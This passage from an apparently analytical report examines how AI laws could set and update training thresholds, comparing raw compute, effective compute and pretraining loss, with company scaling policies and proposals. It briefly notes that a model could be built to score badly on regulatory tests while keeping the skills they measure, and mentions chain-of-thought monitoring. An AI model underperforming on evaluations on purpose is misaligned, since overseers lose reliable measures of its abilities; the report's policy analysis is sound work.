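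The process was slow at first. The 2,000 figure stayed in place for three and a half years before the administration announced a higher one. In the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, Congress also required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The president could raise the notification level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report. The increase announced in July 1999 therefore didn't apply to the notification rule until January 2000, and the administration announced the next increase within weeks. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

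The precedent shows that a government can change a technical limit five times in two and a half years, but it is weaker evidence that an agency would lower one. Each increase gave manufacturers a larger market, and the main objections came from people worried about security. An agency that lowers an AI threshold imposes duties on companies that had none, so it would probably face much stronger resistance.

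Resetting the limit also didn't fix a flaw in what it measured. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective, partly because buyers could get the same power by linking many slower computers. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it kept adjusting a limit on training compute while developers shifted more of the computation from training a model to running it.

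### Expertise, lobbying and legal challenge

The main argument for an agency is that it can learn things a legislature can't easily write into a formula. It can see confidential compute figures and notice when a new training method has made old estimates useless. It can also consider how well society can defend itself.

Expertise hasn't been enough to produce a decision in Europe. In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published six reports on general-purpose models. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), they covered compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches. Almost a year later the threshold was the same. A shortage of staff may be part of the reason, since LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced. But the Commission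 also has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold before it can update it.

Lobbying is likely to favour a higher threshold, because companies know what a lower one would cost them, while the many people who would benefit from closer oversight are mostly unaware of the issue. This problem is worse if the agency can only raise the threshold, since the most that safety advocates could then persuade it to do is leave the threshold unchanged.

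Companies can also challenge a new threshold in court. In the United States, a judge can set aside a regulation if the agency exceeded its power, ignored important evidence or failed to explain its reasoning. Estimates of the efficiency factor differ so widely that, whatever rate an agency chooses, its opponents can cite a credible one several times higher or lower. A new threshold is easier to defend if the law explicitly lets the agency change it, and easier still if the law lists the permitted grounds. The Commission could defend a reduction based on more efficient algorithms by citing Article 51(3), whereas the New York office would have to rely on a general power to implement the Act.

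An agency's power to reset the limit creates uncertainty for firms. A developer planning a large computing cluster wants to know what rules will apply when the cluster is ready, perhaps two years later. The FRONTIER Act's notice period is too short for that, although it protects a training run already under way from a sudden change. This uncertainty is tolerable for a reporting threshold, but under a cap, a reset could make the cluster useless for its main purpose.

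### A published formula or free judgement

A law can reduce both lobbying and uncertainty by requiring the agency to follow a published formula. American merger law does this. Companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain size, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission adjusts that figure each year in line with gross national product, and by 2025 it was $126.4 million. The adjustment causes little argument because government statisticians already publish gross national product. There is no comparable official statistic for algorithmic efficiency, so an AI agency would have to measure efficiency itself before adjusting the limit, and companies would lobby over how to measure it.

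The formula could use the rate of progress or the compute that a given ability currently requires. An agency that uses the rate estimates g each year and divides last year's limit by it. If it estimates 10 in a year when the true factor was 5, the limit ends up half as high as it should be and stays that way, even if every later estimate is correct. The alternative is to choose a reference ability and measure the compute it needs each year:

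Lₙ = L₀ × Cₙ / C₀

Here L₀ is the original limit, C₀ is the compute needed to reach the reference ability at the start, and Cₙ is the compute needed to reach it in year n. The second formula is safer because a mistake in one year's measurement disappears when the agency measures again, but the agency has to keep using the same reference ability even after developers lose interest in it.

A formula adjusts the limit only for the factors written into it. If society's defences improve greatly, the limit still falls, and if developers find a way to add dangerous skills after training, it may not fall far enough. An agency with discretion can account for both, but it can also leave the limit unchanged indefinitely. Under Article 51(3) and all three state laws, the limit stays the same until somebody acts, so anyone who benefits from an outdated limit only has to delay a change.

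A better arrangement would make the limit fall by default and let the agency adjust the rate within bounds. For instance, a law could divide the limit by 3 each year unless the agency published evidence for a different factor between 1 and 10. If lobbying or a lawsuit held up the agency's decision, the default would still apply. Companies could plan around the bounds, and a court could check the agency's evidence without having to decide the right threshold. The agency should also be able to lower a cap at short notice but have to wait before raising it, which is the opposite of what the FRONTIER Act allows.

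## Stating the limit in effective compute

A schedule or an agency's reset gives every developer the same limit, although some developers have much better methods than others. A limit in effective compute allows for this. Each developer multiplies its training compute by its own algorithmic gain since a base year, and the law compares the result with a number that stays the same:

C_eff = G × C

C is the raw training compute. G is the developer's gain, or how many times as much compute the base-year methods would need to produce an equally good model.

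Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ effective FLOP, and two firms each train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Firm A uses base-year methods, so its gain is 1 and its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵, which is within the limit. Firm B's methods are four times as efficient, so its effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶, twice the limit. Firm B would have to halve its training run to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to comply.

A falling limit on raw compute would treat the two firms alike. If methods across the industry had become twice as efficient on average, the raw limit would have fallen from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both firms could then train lawfully, even though matching Firm B's model with base-year methods would take four times as much compute as matching Firm A's.

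Lawmakers could also use a single industry-wide gain of gᵗ, but that would be a fixed schedule in different units, because C × gᵗ ≤ L₀ means the same as C ≤ L₀ / gᵗ. Effective compute improves on a schedule only if a regulator can measure each developer's own gain, G. Lawmakers would then no longer have to forecast g, but someone would have to measure G for every large training run.

### How a regulator could find the gain

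One way to measure the efficiency gain is to train small models with both the old and the new recipes. If the base-year recipe needs 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the developer's current recipe needs 10²¹, the gain is 4. Such runs need little compute. A hundred H100s working at 40% of their peak speed perform 10²¹ FLOP in about seven hours.

The savings from some innovations change with scale, which makes it hard to predict the gain in a full run from small ones. Suppose the gain is 3 in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in runs of 10²¹. These results fit equally well with a gain that rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute and a gain that rises by a third each time. In a planned run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50,000 times as large as the larger of these runs, the gain would be about 9 under the first assumption and about 15 under the second.

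Another method starts from the finished model. The regulator trains a series of models with the base-year recipe and fits a scaling law to their losses:

L = E + K / C^a

L is the loss, E is the error that remains with unlimited compute, and K and a are constants. Solving for C gives the amount of base-year compute that would have reached the new model's loss:

C_eff = (K / (L − E))^(1/a)

The developer's raw compute does not appear in this formula, so it doesn't matter how the developer counted its operations. But small errors in loss become large errors in effective compute. If a is 0.15, a 10% error in L − E changes the effective compute by a factor of about 2. For a model with a loss of 1.9, where E is 1.7, an error of 0.02 in either number is enough to do this. The regulator also has to extrapolate, since nobody is likely to spend 10²⁶ FLOP training a model with outdated methods just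 to check the curve.

A regulator could instead keep an audited list of innovations, each with a tested gain. A developer that used a model design worth a factor of 3 and an optimiser worth 1.3 would have a total gain of 3.9. This calculation is quick, but it overstates the total when innovations overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. The list would also omit methods that developers had kept secret, and those methods may be the main reason one firm is ahead of another.

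| Method | Usable before training? | What the developer discloses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small comparison runs | Yes | Training code, settings and a sample of the data | The gain may differ at full size |
| Scaling-law fit | No | The finished model's loss on a fixed text, or access to the model | Small errors in loss become large ones |
| Audited list | Yes | Which innovations it used | Misses secret methods and double-counts overlapping ones |

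Regulators could combine these methods by approving a run based on small comparison runs, then measuring the finished model's loss. A loss much lower than the small runs had predicted would mean either that the developer had understated its gain or that its methods had worked better at full size. Under a cap, though, regulators would learn this only after the developer had trained a model above the limit. Inspectors could reduce this risk by measuring the loss at intervals during the run.

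Developers would have a reason to make their gain look small. A developer could tune the base-year recipe unusually well, which would make the old methods look more efficient than they were. The regulator can prevent this by running the base-year recipe itself and publishing the results. A developer could also submit a weakened version of its current recipe, so inspectors would have to check that the large cluster was running the submitted code. Measuring the gain would be a modest addition to MIRI's draft treaty, which already requires inspectors to approve the code for large runs, but a big change for a reporting law that relies on developers' own compute figures.

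The law could give developers a reason to cooperate by assuming a high gain, such as 20, unless they prove a lower one. A firm with ordinary methods would then benefit from disclosing them, and a firm that preferred secrecy could train a smaller model. But a firm with a true gain of 40 would say nothing and accept the assumed gain of 20, so the assumed gain would have to be near the top of the plausible range.

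### Anthropic's fourfold rule

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined it as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic planned to estimate it by tracking how capabilities grew with scale, for example through the model's loss on a test set. The policy did not name a base year or a reference model.

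Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and from tools that people connect to a model.

Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a safety buffer. Testing takes time, so a model could pass a danger point between two tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give a warning when a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose the tests give a warning at an effective compute of W. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below W, finds nothing, and tests again at almost 4W, which is still below the roughly 6W at which the model would become dangerous.

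Most of a training run can fall between two such tests. On a cluster of constant size, a 100-day run reaches a quarter of its total compute on day 25 and four times that amount on day 100. A regulator that adopted the rule for a cap would probably want a shorter interval, and Anthropic suggested testing more dangerous models after every doubling.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time for thorough testing. It also dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic's web page *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that staff hadn't explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer and that their techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence.

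A limit stated in effective compute can stay the same as algorithms improve, but lawmakers may struggle to choose the number. Even with full access to its own models and training data, Anthropic couldn't say with confidence how much more effective compute would make a model dangerous.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and no longer has the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Effective compute still appears in a footnote about the speed of AI progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would raise it to about 81-fold.

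### OpenAI's twofold rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a similar but stricter trigger. OpenAI would test its models as often as needed to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The breakthrough condition is useful because a company may recognise a breakthrough before it can measure the gain.

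OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped both conditions. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless existing safeguards address the risk. This includes distilled models whose capabilities have increased unexpectedly. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it was releasing them more often and needed tests that could keep up.

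In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework again. The framework still relied on capability the following month, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI uses compute thresholds where the law requires them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal requirements, relies on them and notes that the Preparedness Framework does not.

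Both companies have thus replaced effective compute with more direct judgements about capability. The measure may still be useful to governments, because a government that enforces a cap has to decide before the model exists, whereas a company can test its own models at any time and has little need for an indirect indicator. However, the companies used effective compute only to schedule tests, so an error of a factor of 2 would have made a test somewhat early or late. Under a cap, the same error could permit a dangerous model or forbid a harmless one.

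### The case against effective compute

Heim and Koessler object that researchers do not agree on which measure of performance to use or when to apply it. Effective compute is relative to the measure chosen, so a model might have "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss" but a different figure relative to a benchmark. Loss is easier to measure, but benchmarks are closer to a model's real-world effects.

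The choice of measure could decide whether a model is legal. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on data improved mainly for programming. The model predicts ordinary text as well as a base-year model trained with twice the compute, and writes code as well as one trained with ten times the compute. Its effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if measured by loss, which is below the limit, but 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if measured by a programming benchmark, which is three times the limit.

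The score also depends on when the model is tested, because developers can greatly improve a model with a little fine-tuning after the main run. It depends on the prompt as well, since a model may score much higher when it reasons step by step than when it answers immediately. Heim and Koessler see no settled rule about which techniques a tester should allow.

If the law uses benchmarks, developers can also manipulate the result by choosing favourable tests, or by building a model that does badly on the tests but well on the skills the tests are meant to measure. Loss is harder to manipulate, though a developer could lower its apparent gain by training mostly on material unlike the regulator's test text.

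Secrecy is another obstacle. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing data on a model's capabilities could expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition. A published value of G would reveal even more, since it directly measures how far ahead the company's methods are. Developers could report it confidentially, but the regulator would then need staff who could check it. Cloud companies could verify raw compute but not how efficient a customer's methods were. In 2024, Heim and Koessler doubted that regulators had the expertise to verify capability claims and found no mature industry of independent testers who could do it for them.

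They also fear that effective compute would give regulators false confidence. It leaves out how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, but it can look like a complete measure of risk because it combines training compute with performance.

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises a further objection in his notes, *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. He points out that nobody can predict what a model trained with 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ FLOP will be able to do. A dangerous ability could appear within a single fourfold increase, even if the smaller model showed no sign of it. This is a problem for Anthropic's old rule, but it applies equally to raw compute, so it is no reason to prefer one unit over the other.

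### Why raw compute may still be worse

In the same discussion, one participant asked why regulators don't use the actual number of operations, a relatively plain fact. The reply was that a good threshold should follow risk as closely as possible, and after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same raw compute can differ greatly in capability. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are such a pair.

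Heim and Koessler argue that effective compute based on loss is only as good an indicator of risk as training compute. That seems too harsh when developers' methods differ. In the earlier example, the two firms use the same raw compute, but comparing their models' losses would show that Firm B has the better model.

A rough estimate of the gain can also be better than none. Limiting raw compute amounts to treating every developer's gain as 1. If a developer's true gain is 10, an estimate of 5 understates its effective compute by a factor of 2, while raw compute understates it by a factor of 10. A rough correction becomes more useful the longer a limit stays in force.

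However, the error in raw compute is the same for any two developers with the same methods, and they can foresee it. An error in estimating G affects one developer. It may lose the right to train a model because an inspector extrapolated a curve badly, and it would then have good grounds for a legal challenge. If the inspector were too lenient instead, the developer's competitors would suspect favouritism.

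For these reasons, raw compute seems the better unit for a reporting threshold. The regulator can lower the number to allow for typical progress, and a mistake does little harm. The case for effective compute is stronger under a cap, because one developer with unusually good methods could defeat the cap's purpose, and inspectors may already have access to the training code. Even then, the law would need a margin for error. If inspectors can estimate G only to within a factor of 2, they would have to stop any run they estimate at more than 5 × 10²⁵ to be sure of preventing models above 10²⁶ effective FLOP.

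### Which computation to count

The formula G × C also requires a value for C, and developers now use compute in many ways besides predicting text. In a 2025 analysis written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so total operations were a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Since then, other uses of compute have grown, and some improve a model far more per operation than pretraining does.

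Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the clearest case. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o additional reasoning training and letting it think for longer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Epoch AI believes that using the same amount of compute for further pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

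DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved in a similar way. It solved 10% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

A plain sum can therefore rank a less capable model above a more capable one. Suppose one developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining alone. Another uses 4 × 10²⁵ on pretraining and 4 × 10²⁴ on reasoning, totaling 4.4 × 10²⁵. A limit of 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would forbid the first model and allow the second, although the second is probably much better at science and mathematics.

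The regulator could try to correct this by giving each kind of compute its own gain:

C_eff = G₁C₁ + G₂C₂ + …

If an operation spent on reasoning training were worth 20 spent on pretraining, the second model would have 4 × 10²⁵ + 20 × 4 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. But the factor of 20 would not hold for other models, because reasoning training depends on a strong pretrained model. The same 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve much less with a weak one, but would still count as 8 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP under the formula. Epoch AI finds that researchers poorly understand how much each kind of compute contributes, and understand even less about how the two interact.

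The balance between training stages was also changing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started with a tenth of pretraining's compute would catch up in four to seven months. Such growth can't last, because once reasoning training takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. But a regulator who had fixed the weights for each stage at the start of such a period would soon have had to revise them.

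### Teachers, synthetic data and reward models

Some of the compute that makes a model capable is used to train or run other models. Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute in distillation: training the small student model, training the larger teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs that the student imitates. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student.

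Adding the teacher's compute to the student's can cause double counting. Suppose a student takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and performs as well as a base-year model trained with 10²⁵. Its effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP, and its gain is 10, which already includes what it learned from the teacher. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the regulator added this before multiplying by 10, the student's effective compute would come to 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about fifty times too much. Regulators should therefore multiply the gain only by the compute used to calculate it, which here is the student's own 10²⁴ FLOP. They could also add the teacher's compute without multiplying it, as Aguirre's rules do, but then a weak student would count for as much as a strong one.

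Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o had written, and Epoch AI puts the compute for generating it at about 25% of the pretraining budget, an unusually high share. President Biden's executive order, unlike the EU's rules, left such compute out. Regulators may struggle to count it, because a developer that buys text from another company's model may not know how many operations went into it. Counting rules also do not neatly cover other ways that developers use models to prepare data. Models can filter and improve existing data, and Kimi K2's developers had models generate whole training exercises, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

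Regulators also leave out the compute used to build reward models. A reward model scores a system's answers during reinforcement learning, so its quality limits what the system can learn. To build one, a developer may have to generate and assess millions of answers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a reward model and a "universal verifier". If a developer uses one reward model to train ten systems, the regulator has to decide whether to divide the reward model's compute among them or count it in full for each.

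Some improvements use no training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to software tools and data. A regulator could measure the effective compute of either the model alone or the complete product, and the product's would be higher.

Epoch AI notes that policymakers could keep up with more efficient pretraining by updating their thresholds from time to time. Such updates probably won't be enough for new kinds of training whose effects nobody can yet predict. Effective compute can reflect these effects only if the performance measure does. Loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of reasoning training, which teaches a model to solve problems but does little to improve its predictions of the next word. Small comparison runs are also likely to miss the gain, since it depends on a strong pretrained model. To count reasoning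 training properly, a regulator would have to base effective compute on benchmark scores, which means testing what each large model can do.

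## Adjusting the limit without testing what models can do

Capability evaluations are slow, developers can influence the results, and a regulator can run them only on existing models. Whether a regulator can adjust a limit without these evaluations depends on whether it needs to know how fast algorithms are improving, how capable a model must be before it is dangerous, or how much developers have improved a model after pretraining.

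A regulator can find the rate of improvement without evaluations by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same pretraining loss, as Ho and colleagues did. It needs evaluations only if it prefers to hold a benchmark score constant, which is how the software estimates in Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* were made.

Without evaluations, a regulator could only guess the dangerous level, because nobody can tell from a model's loss whether the model could carry out a cyberattack. The regulator also needs evaluations to detect gains made after pretraining. Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so later improvements don't change it.

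In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers put the limit on loss itself, rather than use loss to estimate an efficiency factor and lower a compute limit to match.

### How a limit on loss adjusts itself

A loss limit bars developers from pretraining a model whose loss is below a set figure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate loss. The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this value over all the tokens in a test text.

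If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69, and if it gave 0.4, the loss is 0.92. A loss of 0.70 therefore means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

Better algorithms reach the forbidden loss with less compute, so the largest lawful training run shrinks without a schedule. The scaling law from the previous section makes this precise. If a developer's methods are G times as efficient as those of a base year, its loss after C operations is

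L = E + K / (G × C)^a

Suppose base-year methods need C* operations to reach the limit. A developer with a gain of G gets there after

C_max = C* / G

A loss limit should give the same result as an effective-compute limit, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate G or extrapolate a curve. If algorithms become ten times as efficient in a year, the largest lawful run shrinks to a tenth of its size, and if progress stops, it stays the same size.

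Measuring loss takes little computation. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, so running Llama 405B over ten million tokens requires about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A hundred H100s at 40% of their peak speed would finish in under four minutes.

A regulator can also enforce the limit before a forbidden model exists. Loss falls gradually during pretraining, so inspectors can measure it at intervals and stop the run in time. They would need to leave a margin, because developers usually reduce the size of each update to the model towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss quickly.

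Recent disclosures strengthen the case for limiting loss instead of compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many had taken far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Those runs were below the thresholds in the Californian and New York laws, and well below the 10²⁷ FLOP that EconoTimes gave for leading models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, expects that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, but a loss limit would still apply to such a company.

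A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus prefers loss to compute for the same reason, that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute alone doesn't account for. This was a personal comment, and it appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

### OpenAI's proposal

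In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argues that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. In Pachocki's account, most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Loss measures how well a model predicts, so following it should track the source of new abilities. Loss also covers a broad range of skills in a single number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

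OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-4.5 0.876 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732.

Pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

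Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. If the 2026 rate continued, OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 almost two and a half years.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces in full the proposal's central paragraph, which calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI system's written reasoning for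 signs of misbehaviour. The proposal doesn't give a number for the first limit or name anyone to enforce it. Several OpenAI employees later said the proposal wasn't meant as a specific rule.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Loss is hard to compare between companies. It isn't linked to evaluations that a developer could use to decide what to do about a model. It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach.

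Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to judge how large an improvement a given fall in loss is. If the floor on OpenAI's test is 0.60, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove 24% of the avoidable error and, under the scaling law with a = 0.15, take about 6.4 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall would remove only 7% and take about 1.7 times as much compute.

The lack of any known link between loss and danger is a bigger problem than the floor. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 comes from extrapolating recent progress, and the proposal says of the abilities expected there, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". When OpenAI released the chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator can enforce a loss limit without capability evaluations, but it can't use loss to work out where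 the limit should be.

### Comparing loss between companies

Companies use different programs, called tokenizers, to divide text into tokens, so their losses per token aren't comparable. One tokenizer may cut a text into a few long tokens and another may cut it into many short ones. Short tokens are easier to predict, since the end of a word can often be guessed from its beginning. Using shorter tokens therefore lowers the average loss per token, even though the model is no better at predicting the text.

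Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,200 bytes of text, where a byte is roughly one English letter.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the text | 300 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Total loss | 210 | 240 |
| Loss per byte | 0.175 | 0.20 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but is the worse model, because its total error on the text is larger. A limit of 0.65 per token would forbid Model B and allow Model A. A limit of 0.19 per byte would forbid Model A, the better model, as the regulator intended.

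Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies most involved in the debate, split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a simple per-token limit would make its models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they seem to be right, since dividing by bytes removes the distortion. Davidmanheim objects that a company proposing a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

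*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company also measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the Claude and GPT curves are comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 has a published loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 0.761, but this doesn't mean that Claude makes a third as many errors.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. The text would have to be new to every model, so the regulator would need to keep it secret or replace it regularly. Replacement text may be harder or easier to predict than the original, but the regulator could correct for this by running an old model on the old and new sets. If the old model's loss were 5% higher on the new set, the regulator could raise the limit by about 5%.

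The choice of text also affects the result. OpenAI's test consists of code, and recent models have trained on more code than older ones, so the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of this change. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. At the 2026 rate, an error of 0.01 in loss equals about three weeks of progress. A large test set of mixed text would reduce both problems.

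### Models with the same loss and different abilities

On 4 December Anthropic responded to OpenAI by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool and a way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but names three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Three unreleased models then reached 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The loss fell by 0.063 in the first period, which lasted about three years, and by another 0.025 in the next seven months.

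Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for several models with almost the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
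| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost identical. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit can also forbid a model while allowing a more capable one. A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

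A limit based on loss can also miss progress over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but probably would not have affected OpenAI's reasoning models until GPT-5.3, when the company's pretraining began to improve again.

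Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that AI laws relied on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. The faster rise in capability scores from April 2024 fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was falling by only 0.022 a year at that point, so a regulator watching only loss would have missed the acceleration.

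The opposite happened in 2026, when loss began falling much faster but the rise in capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much. The relationship between loss and capability varies even within one company. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the capability score rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by only 0.002. Between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's November model, the score rose by 6.9 points while loss fell by 0.012. Loss fell about four times as much per point gained in the later comparison.

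Among models from the same period with similar post-training, lower loss still goes with greater capability. The November model has the lowest loss of any Anthropic model and the highest score, 186.3. Loss is therefore a reasonable early warning that a much stronger model is coming, which is the use Kaplan accepts.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

A loss limit would slow AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on better pretraining. Ivanov tried to measure that dependence in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models with public weights. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

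Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), using only text that appeared after the models' training data ended. The losses were adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score S from its base model's loss L and its release date t:

S = b₀ − b₁L + b₂t

The coefficient b₂ measures how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss. Its estimated value was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

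If the result holds more widely, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov doesn't see this as a flaw in the proposal, because half speed may be a useful slowdown or even the right one. The choice of test text made little difference to the 52% figure, which weakens the criticism that OpenAI's results depend on measuring loss on code. Analysing one developer's models at a time changed the figure more, but the margin of error still included 52%.

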